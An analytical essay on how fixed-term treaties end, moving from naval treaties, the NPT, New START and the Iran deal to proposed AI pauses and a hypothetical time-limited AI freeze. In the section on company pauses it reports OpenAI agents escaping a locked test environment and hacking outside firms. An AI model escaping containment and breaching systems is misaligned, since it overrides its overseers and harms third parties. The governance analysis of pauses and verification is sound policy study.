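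States can commit themselves for two periods at once, or for one period and then renegotiate. Renegotiating takes resources, but it lets them reset the split using what they have learned. If e could be large, a limited term is worth more to cautious states because it keeps them from being stuck with a bad split. With a lot of noise, states learn little in the first period and gain less from renegotiating. When Koremenos extends the model to many periods, the first term should also be longer when there is more noise.

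She illustrates this with a gain of 8, which the states expect to split equally, and an error of −2, 0 or 2. An error of 2 gives one state 6 and the other 2. If errors of −2 and 2 each have a probability of 0.3, the states do slightly better with one long agreement. As those probabilities rise towards 0.5, a renegotiated agreement becomes better. But the difference is small, since both kinds of agreement score roughly 5.4 on her scale of benefits, compared with 5.1 to 5.2 for no agreement. The length of an agreement can determine whether states sign at all only if one of them might lose outright by joining.

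### How well the NPT fits

Koremenos uses the NPT as her case study. The difference in what each side stood to lose helps explain why nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states wanted different terms. At worst, the nuclear-weapon states would find that their weapons were useless and had been a waste of money. A non-nuclear-weapon state might find itself disarmed among armed neighbours. Even if both groups expected the same average gain, the non-nuclear-weapon states had much more to fear from a permanent commitment.

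She cites an analysis of a 1968 UN debate on the treaty, which found that 62 percent of speakers raised concerns about security guarantees. If the nuclear-weapon states disarmed, as Article VI intended, their promises to protect allies would also become less credible, giving those allies more reason to want their own weapons. *Networked Nonproliferation* similarly argues that states avoid long, inflexible agreements when they don't know how a technology will develop.

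Some of this uncertainty disappeared during the 25 years. By the mid-1970s the nuclear-weapon states had concluded that using nuclear explosions for civil engineering would not bring the expected benefits, so other states lost nothing by giving them up. In 1985 an American official reported that virtually all US exports of enriched uranium since 1980 had gone to parties to the treaty. Other doubts lasted longer, and the 1980 review conference failed to agree on a final document because the parties still disagreed about how technology sharing and disarmament were working. Essentially all the parties arrived in New York in 1995 already favouring some extension, according to interviews that Koremenos cites.

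The model explains why states wanted a fixed term better than it explains their 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent. In the model, states renegotiate to restore the split of gains they originally expected. In New York, the parties kept the treaty's obligations unchanged, and the non-nuclear-weapon states received political promises instead. Koremenos herself attributes the outcome partly to a Canadian argument that permanence would bind the nuclear-weapon states to their disarmament duty permanently. That argument concerned leverage and had little to do with what anyone had learned since 1970.

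Koremenos also assumes in her model that the states' relative bargaining power stays the same. She acknowledges that a state which had gained more than expected would usually be in a stronger position at the next negotiation, which makes renegotiation less attractive. She leaves this effect out partly because some agreements involve small sums compared with a country's economy. That is a fair simplification for a research venture, but a treaty on battleships or nuclear weapons directly affects the parties' power.

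Some of the trailing states knew what they were getting. Japan, for example, knew in 1922 that it would have 60 percent of the American tonnage, and its navy objected to that figure from the start.

Alexander Wendt, whose reply appears in the same volume, questions the assumption in such models that states can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. When states can't do that, he suggests, they may be better off with simple, rigid rules than with flexible ones, because they are likely to misjudge each adjustment. The Swiss saw rapid technical change as a reason to refuse an unlimited commitment to the NPT, but on Wendt's reasoning it could equally be a reason for a firm rule.

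Wendt also argues that states sometimes choose terms because they consider them proper, whatever the costs and benefits. Koremenos's equations don't include rank, but Wendt's argument would help explain why Japan cared about having a ratio at all, and why Iran wanted a promise that it would eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state.

### How common fixed terms are

To test her ideas more widely, Koremenos later assembled a random sample of 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004. One group of researchers recorded the problem each agreement was meant to solve and another recorded its terms, so that neither judgement would influence the other. She reports that about 60 percent of the agreements involved high uncertainty about the future, and that statistical tests strongly supported the prediction that such agreements would tend to have fixed terms. *Contracting around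 International Uncertainty* adds that risk-averse states are more likely to choose a fixed term.

*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on the sample, notes that treaty law presumes an agreement lasts indefinitely if its text doesn't specify a duration. States must therefore deliberately choose a fixed term, and some do so repeatedly. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on American farm exports, each covering different goods and quantities. Their cooperation lasted a decade, although they kept replacing the agreements that governed it.

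The sample shows that fixed terms are a normal part of treaty practice, but it is weaker evidence about arms control because it gives a sale of cotton and tobacco the same weight as a treaty on nuclear weapons. It also includes only agreements that states concluded, so it cannot show how often talks failed because the parties wanted terms of different lengths.

### Easier to enforce but harder to agree

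States that expect to deal with each other for many years have more to lose by cheating, an advantage of longer agreements that Koremenos does not emphasise in her model. Political scientists call this the "shadow of the future". Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that the same expectation also makes agreement harder to reach. States have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them, and the longer the terms will last, the more reason each state has to hold out for better ones.

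Suppose a government values each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's, a discount factor of 0.9. A concession worth 1 a year is then worth 10 in total under a permanent agreement, but only about 4.1 under a five-year one. The government should therefore be willing to accept more than twice as much loss from delay to win the concession permanently as to win it for five years.

Among these cases, the 1972 missile freeze most clearly shows a time limit helping an agreement, since its short term made the unequal missile totals easier for senators to approve. The Iran talks were more complicated because the two sides were also bargaining over how long the deal would last. Every extra year made it more valuable to the six powers and more burdensome to Iran, which is why the powers could ask for twenty years and Iran could offer five.

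Koremenos replies to Fearon that a series of limited agreements can solve both problems. The first bargain has lower stakes because it will not last, but a state that cheats still risks losing the agreements that would follow. This works only if the parties think the series is likely enough to continue, and she notes that the United States left the coffee agreement at the end of one of its terms. She also points out that Fearon's results depend on his model's assumption that each side waits for the other to give in, and that they disappear if the sides take turns making offers.

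Formal penalties could make arms agreements less reliant on future cooperation, but not all agreements have them. Koremenos (2011) observes that the NPT has no formal provisions for punishing violators, although its parties have serious reasons to worry about cheating. She argues that the parties understood punishment to be possible even without a written provision. Enforcement of such a treaty depends heavily on what states expect in the years ahead, and an approaching end date weakens those expectations.

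### When power is about to shift

An expiry date can also signal a coming change in power. A state may sincerely intend to behave well after a restriction ends, but it cannot bind itself in advance, because by then it will be stronger and may have a different government. Powell (2004) finds this commitment problem in models of coups and secessionist civil wars, and in Fearon's 1995 work on wars between states. In each model, one side is about to gain power quickly, cannot commit to sharing what it will gain, and cannot concede enough now to make up for it.

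Suppose two states share benefits worth 10 a year, or 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and the stronger one is about to decline. If it fights now, it gets 60, its rival gets 20, and the war destroys the other 20. If it waits, its rival will be strong enough from next year to leave it only 3 a year, which is worth 27 today. Even if the rival gives up the whole 10 this year, the declining state gets only 37, so it prefers to fight.

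Both would be better off if the declining state received 6 a year indefinitely, which would be worth 60 to it and 40 to its rival. But the rival cannot guarantee that it will keep giving this much once it is stronger. If the shift were milder, and the declining state could still count on 6 a year after this one, giving it 10 this year would be enough to keep the peace, since the total would be worth 10 + 54 = 64.

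Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a mechanism of this kind is common to several causes of war, including preventive war, in which a state attacks now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. Tingley adds that expecting a long future makes the problem worse when bargaining strength will shift, because the declining state has more years of disadvantage to fear. In Fearon's enforcement phase, a long future encourages states to comply, but neither side in that game is about to become much stronger.

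The 2015 argument over the Iran deal was largely about a commitment problem, since Iran's government could not bind its successors after the limits expired. Benjamin Netanyahu's proposal to replace the dates with conditions would have moved the problem to Iran's opponents, who could not have bound themselves to judge those conditions fairly.

The deal's staggered dates make sense on Powell's reasoning, because several small shifts are easier to compensate for than one large one. But analysts expected most of the fall in Iran's breakout time to come between 2026 and 2031, so the dates did not spread the change very evenly.

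Britain, France and Germany faced a harder version of the problem in 2025. Their power to restore UN sanctions was expiring, and once it lapsed, Iran could not have given it back if later talks failed.

The restricted state may also turn to force. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes a powerful state that holds back a weaker state's economic growth for fear of what it will become. The weaker state may then choose war despite its poor chances, because a victory would let it invest freely. The paper is about economic growth, but its argument suggests that an end date could help in arms control. A weaker state that knows its restriction will end can wait, which would do it much less harm than fighting.

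### The last period in numbers

The clearest argument against fixed terms concerns the last period before they end. Suppose two states agree to a limit, and each gets 3 per period if both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 once and the other gets 0. After that, the agreement breaks down and each gets 1 per period. The discount factor is again 0.9.

With no end date, both sides have good reason to comply. Complying forever yields 3 per period, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 if each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Cheating at once yields 5 now and 1 in each later period, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14.

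Now suppose the agreement will definitely end after period ten. In that period a state has no future cooperation to lose, so it gains 2 by cheating. Both states can work this out, so each expects the other to cheat. But if cooperation will collapse in period ten whatever happens, neither state has a reason to hold back in period nine, and both will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to period eight and all the way back to the first. Game theorists call this unravelling. If nothing else affected the states' choices, no agreement of this kind with a known end date would work.

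Many agreements with end dates do work, partly because states hope to renew them. Suppose that if both states comply through period ten, they will make the agreement permanent with probability q. In period ten, permanent renewal is worth 27 to each state and breakdown is worth 9. A state that cheats then gains 2 but gives up its chance of renewal, for an expected loss of 18q. It will comply if 18q is at least 2, so q must be at least about 0.11. If the states will comply in the last period, they will also comply in the earlier ones, when they have even more to lose.

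A one-in-nine chance of renewal seems easy to provide, but the threshold depends heavily on the other numbers.

| Version of the example | Gain from cheating | Value of renewal lost | Lowest q at which states comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Renewal for only five more periods | 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 |
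| Cheating pays 15 instead of 5 | 12 | 18 | 0.67 |

The five-period version assumes that both states comply throughout the second term, even though that term would also have a last period. In the version where cheating is more tempting because it brings a big military advantage, the states hold back only if the chance of renewal is at least two in three.

The example also assumes that both states value renewal equally, which is unlikely in an unequal agreement. Suppose renewal on the same terms would give the trailing state only 1.2 per period, compared with 1 if the agreement broke down. Even if renewal were otherwise certain, the trailing state would then lose at most 1.8 by cheating, which is less than the 2 it would gain. A leading state's offer to renew the old terms may therefore be worth almost nothing to the trailing state.

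### Preparing without cheating

The example's most important omission is lawful preparation for expiry. A state in the example can only comply or cheat, and cheating ends the agreement. In practice, a government that complies fully can still design ships, stockpile plutonium under inspection or store centrifuges without rotors. The other side may be alarmed, but it has no violation to punish.

Suppose also that preparing in the last period reduces a state's payoff by 1. The preparations are worth 4 to the state if the agreement lapses and nothing if the parties renew it. A state therefore gains by preparing whenever 4 × (1 − q) is more than 1, which is true for any q below 0.75. This means a state has reason to cheat only if renewal is very unlikely, but has reason to prepare unless renewal is very likely. At q = 0.5, both states would obey the agreement to the last day while preparing for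 its end.

Those preparations may also affect q. If each state sees the other preparing and concludes that renewal is less likely, it will prepare more. If q falls below 0.11, both states will have reason to cheat as well.

The sum also leaves out states outside the agreement and assumes that each member discovers cheating immediately, whereas inspectors may take months. It treats each government's aims as fixed, although the Japanese navy of 1934 had very different leaders from the one that accepted the Washington treaty.

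### What climate agreements add

Economists have closely studied how the approaching renegotiation of a climate agreement affects investment. In a survey of the subject, Harstad treats these agreements as incomplete contracts, which can limit emissions but may leave each country to decide how much to invest in clean technology.

That creates a hold-up problem. Suppose a country can spend 10 on clean technology that will save it 16. It can then cut emissions more cheaply, so other countries may ask it to make deeper cuts in the next agreement. If those deeper cuts cost it half of the saving, it will be left with 8, which is less than it spent. A country that expects this will invest too little before the talks. The problem arises less often with longer agreements because there are fewer negotiations.

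Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that this hold-up problem can encourage countries to join an agreement. If countries could write their investments into the agreement, the problem would disappear, but most would prefer to stay out and let others do the work. If they cannot, the problem returns at every negotiation, and only large coalitions commit to long agreements. A country may then join to make the coalition large enough to choose a long agreement.

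Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) narrow this result by distinguishing technologies that are slow to build from those that are quick to build. In their model, countries underinvest only in the slow technology, and only in the last period of the contract. If the fast technology is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters, which removes the incentive for many countries to join.

A negotiation can distort what states build beforehand. In climate talks, a country with more clean technology is easier to press for deeper cuts, so it has a reason to invest too little. The distortion usually runs the other way in arms control, because a country with more ships or centrifuges can threaten to do more if the talks fail. That gives it a reason to invest too much. Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, for instance, became one of the main things the United States wanted it to give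 up in 2026.

The difference between slow and fast technologies also applies to other restrictions. Japan had to start designing the *Yamato* while the naval limits were still in force, whereas the United States and Russia could wait until New START expired to load their bombers. Slow weapons encourage early preparation, which gives the other side time to notice and respond. Fast weapons require less preparation but leave less warning once the restriction ends.

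The result on participation is much harder to apply to arms agreements. A country that stays out of a climate agreement benefits when others cut their emissions, but it poses no military threat by staying out. A country outside an arms agreement may be the rival the members fear. China's growing arsenal made New START less attractive to the United States, which could not solve that problem by choosing a longer term with Russia.

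### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Restricted side | Who feared the expiry | What they could build meanwhile | Rule for extension | What happened at the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | All parties, with Japan capped at 60 percent of the American and British tonnage | Mainly the United States and Britain, which wanted to keep the ratio | Cruisers, freely until 1930; ships up to the caps; designs for larger battleships | The Washington caps continued unless one party gave notice; the building holiday simply ended | Japan gave notice, the caps lapsed and Britain laid down two battleships the next day |
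| NPT, 1970–95 | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Most parties, including many restricted ones | Civil enrichment plants and plutonium stocks; larger arsenals for the nuclear-weapon states | A majority chose between indefinite duration and further fixed terms | The parties made the treaty permanent without a vote |
| Missile freeze, 1972–77 | Both sides, with fewer launchers for the United States | Neither side very much | More warheads per missile, and larger missiles | None; a new treaty was to replace it | Both governments said they would keep to the limits |
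| New START, 2011–26 | Both sides equally | Russia offered another year; American officials were divided from outside experts | Spare warheads in storage | One extension of up to five years, used in 2021 | The limits lapsed with no successor |
| JCPOA, from 2015 | Iran | Israel, Gulf states and American critics | Better centrifuges, under limits that loosened over time | None for the nuclear limits | The deal broke down before the main nuclear dates; three European states restored UN sanctions before losing the power to do so |

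Five cases are too few to separate all these influences, and the Iran deal did not last long enough to test its main dates. Still, some explanations fit the table better than others.

The length of the term explains little. The five-year missile freeze and the NPT's 25-year term both ended quietly. The naval limits and New START, with its extension, each lasted about 15 years, and neither had an adequate successor. People were already arguing over the Iran deal's main terms of 10 and 15 years in the summer the parties reached it.

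It mattered more whether the parties wanted a similar restriction to continue. In 1977 and 1995 most of them did, so renewal was both likely and worth having. Japan and Iran did not, so an offer to renew the same terms gave them little reason to hold back.

Inequality alone does not explain the difference. The NPT became permanent even though its parties had the most unequal status of the five agreements, while New START lapsed despite setting equal limits.

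The rule for extension mattered when the parties disagreed. Japan could end the Washington treaty by itself, but under the NPT's majority rule, Malaysia and Nigeria could object to making the treaty permanent but not block it. When the parties agreed, as in 1977, they did not need an extension clause.

In these cases, countries cheated less in the final period than the simple example predicts. By 1935 there was little chance that Japan would renew the naval limits, yet it kept to the building holiday until the end. Russia seems to have stayed close to New START's numerical limits even after it stopped sharing data. Iran openly broke its limits, but it began after the American withdrawal and years before the limits were due to end.

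Lawful preparation explains a good part of this. Japan's designers were still at work, which was legal, so the country had little to gain by laying keels early. Doing so would also have given the United States, with its much larger economy, a reason to stop observing the limits sooner.

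## How proposed AI pauses would end

No two governments have yet agreed to halt work on advanced AI. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed ways to stop or slow it, and some companies have briefly stopped part of their own work. Some of the proposed pauses would end on a set date, some when a condition was met, and others when someone in authority decided to end them.

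### Six months, at least

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "for at least 6 months". The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. The words "at least" set a minimum length for the pause but no maximum.

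The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) marked the end of the letter's six months on 22 September. More than 30,000 people had signed by then, but no leading laboratory had paused. A treaty's term normally starts when its restrictions take effect, whereas the letter's six months ran from its publication and so expired without a pause.

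In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their risks, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours slowing down, though not stopping, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, the length of a pause matters less than what researchers can do during it.

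### Twenty years, a decade, "an extra year or two"

*A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers, covers a much longer period. In its first phase, countries would adopt laws and build institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. According to the plan, if governments do this properly, nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, for the next 20 years. A later phase would add international institutions to prevent rivalry between states from ending the controls.

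The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its own plan in July 2026. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments might start with domestic rules and try to extend them internationally later.

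Amodei would settle for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He wants companies to spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

These figures describe how long dangerous AI should be delayed. None of them sets a date for a restriction to lapse, as a sunset clause would. A government could adopt the measures in *A Narrow Path* without promising to lift them in year 20. Amodei's extra year or two is the difference between when dangerous models would appear with his measures and without them, so no one could identify the date it ended.

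### A wait that restarts with every model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a time-limited restriction on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and progress could accelerate beyond human control. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

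Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, which at least reaches the lower end of Amodei's year or two.

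These totals are upper limits, unless the agency extends a wait. A company could continue its research with older models during each wait, so it would lose less time than the full length of the wait. The proposed law would therefore probably gain less than a year and a half on Häggström's assumption, and Anthropic's own rule would probably gain much less than three months.

### Until a condition is met

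In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a statement that set conditions for ending a ban instead of an end date. The one-sentence statement, given in full in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this differs from the temporary pause requested in the 2023 letter.

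The phrase "not lifted before" makes consensus and public support necessary for ending the ban, but the statement does not require the ban to end once both exist. Under the JCPOA, by contrast, the inspectors' approval would have obliged the European Union to lift sanctions.

The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. If 80 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be safe, some governments might call that a broad consensus, while others might object that a fifth of researchers remained unconvinced. The public might also approve in one country but not in another.

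In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) develop a conditional halt in much more detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research leading towards superintelligence, but current, safe applications would remain available. Much of the agreement concerns verification, because the parties would not trust each other.

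The halt would last until AI development could proceed without risks such as human extinction, misuse and geopolitical instability. Taken literally, this condition might never be met because, as Amodei points out, nobody can reduce risks to exactly zero. In practice, the parties would have to agree on how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

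MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance suggests a short pause first, so that governments can prepare a stable, long-term moratorium. The short pause would be a stopgap, like the missile freeze of 1972. The moratorium would give researchers time to understand AI well enough to solve the safety problems with confidence.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The act would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was operating and had established clear rules and procedures for reviewing models.

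The condition for ending that pause is easier to check than scientific consensus, but it measures the government's progress in writing rules and is little evidence of whether AI has become safer. An administration could prolong the pause by working slowly or end it early with weak rules, depending on its view of AI. The bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

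A pause prompted by a single dangerous discovery can also have conditions for ending. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI companies, would have a developer stop certain work if its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and pause related work. They would resume only after analysing the danger and putting adequate precautions in place.

### Pauses that somebody would have to call

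In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counts 1,224 signatories from the leading AI companies to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories want the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate pause, and it leaves both the start and the end of any slowdown to a later decision.

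The signatories want such tools because companies may be close to automating AI research, and nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. That makes it hard to choose a date in advance. Anthropic had made a similar request in June, calling for a mechanism to let developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause development (Quartz, 2026).

Amodei's position on a pause is less clear. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, his September essay describes four levels of possible coordination with China, the highest being a full pause. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads part of this as an objection to a pause without China, and asks him to say whether he would want one that included everybody. Amodei does worry that authoritarian states might build AI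 first, but his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would also count against a worldwide pause.

Instead, he wants an agency to set capability thresholds and block companies from training or deploying models that cross one without matching improvements in safety. He suggests no values for the thresholds, so the agency would have broad freedom to decide when work could resume.

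| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, voluntarily | A date, no earlier than six months |
| *A Narrow Path* | Development of AI that people cannot control | Developers in countries that adopt the plan | No expiry date; the 20 years are an aim |
| One-sentence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Not before scientific consensus and public support |
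| Scher and colleagues | Training above a certain scale, and dangerous research | Members of a coalition led by the United States and China | A condition: development can proceed without the stated risks |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Advanced AI development | American developers | A condition: a new agency has rules in force |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Development and use of superintelligence | Any person or entity | Permanent, unless Congress repeals it |
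| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | A later decision |
| Amodei, waiting period | Using a much more capable model to develop its successor | Leading AI companies | A date 60 to 90 days on, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei, thresholds | Training or deploying models that are too capable for their safeguards | Leading AI companies | An agency's decision |

### How companies ended their own pauses

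In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. After further incidents, OpenAI announced another pause in September, this time for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in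 place.

OpenAI moved from a two-week pause to one that would end when the company was confident that resuming was safe. OpenAI would make that judgment itself, even though it wanted to resume.

Anthropic's delay of its next model has a planned end date and a condition for extending it. The company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building the model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. Diario TI describes the delay and the company's other voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

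Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. A company in such a close race has a strong commercial reason to be satisfied by January.

### Who would certify that a condition had been met

Amodei accepts that the public should not rely on companies to judge themselves. He wants outside evaluators, from groups such as the AI testing organisation METR, to work inside each company with the same access as employees. They would check its training practices and confirm that it had spent enough time on safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks companies should also agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

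Companies have let evaluators in, thezvi notes, but have not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. He also asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. Without an answer, evaluators could report a problem but might have no power to keep a pause in force.

An agency with legal powers could do that. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a board of independent experts would advise the new federal agency. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's proposal would make the regulator a single point of failure because it does not explain how to keep officials honest. This is a serious objection to any condition that requires judgement. A fixed date gives officials much less power over when the pause ends, but it may arrive before the safety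 work is done.

An international pause would be harder to certify. Amodei offers the SALT talks as a model for a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building might be able to tell the difference, but the United States and China would have to admit them to some of their most closely guarded laboratories.

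### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. None of these aims requires either country to stop developing AI.

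After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The public therefore has no text showing how long the understanding is supposed to last or how either government could end it.

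## Would a time-limited AI freeze reassure trailing states or start a race to its end?

No group of countries has tried a freeze on AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes efforts to reach such an agreement as "still in very early stages". Forecasts of what would happen when a freeze expired have to rest on the arms control record, simple models and the AI industry's current growth.

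Suppose the United States, China and every other country able to train the most capable AI models agree to stop training better ones for two years. Like Japan in 1930, the trailing states would have to judge whether the end date made their position acceptable. Every country would also know when they could all resume.

### A freeze in place and a cap at the leader's level

A freeze in place would stop every developer at its best existing model, while a cap at the leader's level would at first stop only the leader. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a limit on the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use in one training run. If governments set the limit at the size of the leader's largest run, everyone else could still build up to it.

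Catching up might take longer than the size of the gap suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries, one six months behind the other. The follower gets about four-fifths of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, so they are illustrative. If they were right, a trailing state would be level with the leader for the second year of a two-year cap.

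A limit on compute would not stop the leader's models from improving either because, as Finke points out, developers would keep refining their training data and algorithms. To freeze capability, governments would also have to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, but research would be much harder to inspect than the size of a data centre.

### What would keep growing during the halt

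During a halt on large training runs, developers could lawfully increase almost all the inputs to such runs. Much of the evidence on how fast these inputs grow comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks industry trends.

- Companies would still need chips to run existing models for their users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.
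- The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.
- Researchers could find better algorithms by experimenting on small models. By the rough estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025), new ways of refining a model after its main training cut the compute needed for that main training about tenfold, with no loss of performance.
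- Developers could collect data and write practice tasks for the next model, which is slow work at any time.
- They could also hire staff and train them.

Inspectors could count chips and measure power supplies, but they probably could not measure an unpublished algorithm or a team's experience. Similarly, the naval treaties limited the size and guns of finished ships but not the design of larger ones.

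Some versions of a pause would let companies keep using their chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments could require companies to use all their compute to serve users during a pause. This would be fairly simple to enforce and would keep revenue coming in, some of which companies would probably spend on more chips.

### The first day after a two-year halt

According to Epoch AI's 2025 article, training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing fivefold a year. If usable compute kept growing at that rate through a two-year halt, then on the first day afterwards a developer could start a training run 25 times (5 × 5) as large as any before it. If the agreement limited chip growth to 1.5-fold a year, the largest possible run would be only 2.25 times as large.

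The first figure is an upper bound, mainly because it describes training runs rather than the supply of chips. A company can enlarge its biggest run without buying more chips, by training for longer or taking chips from other work, but it soon exhausts both options. Chip stocks have grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

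| Growth per year | What has grown at about this rate | Largest possible run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Training compute of the largest models | 25 times larger |
| 4 times | OpenAI's computing power | 16 times larger |
| 3 times | World stock of AI computing power in 2025 | 9 times larger |
| 2.5 times | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 6.25 times larger |
| 1.5 times | Nothing yet; a limit that governments might set | 2.25 times larger |

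Companies would probably also order fewer chips if they could not train with them. And a training run that began the day the halt ended would take months to produce a finished model.

These figures limit only the size of the training run. A developer would also gain from two years of better algorithms and data, which would make each unit of compute more productive.

### How far behind the trailing states are

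Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in capability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is a rough measure of how long a well-equipped follower takes to match the leader's earlier level.

It does not measure the gap between the United States and China, because American companies publish some open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Finke puts that gap at about seven months. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

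The gap in hardware looks much wider. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. One site is weak evidence of a country's total capacity, but its size affects how large a training run it can hold.

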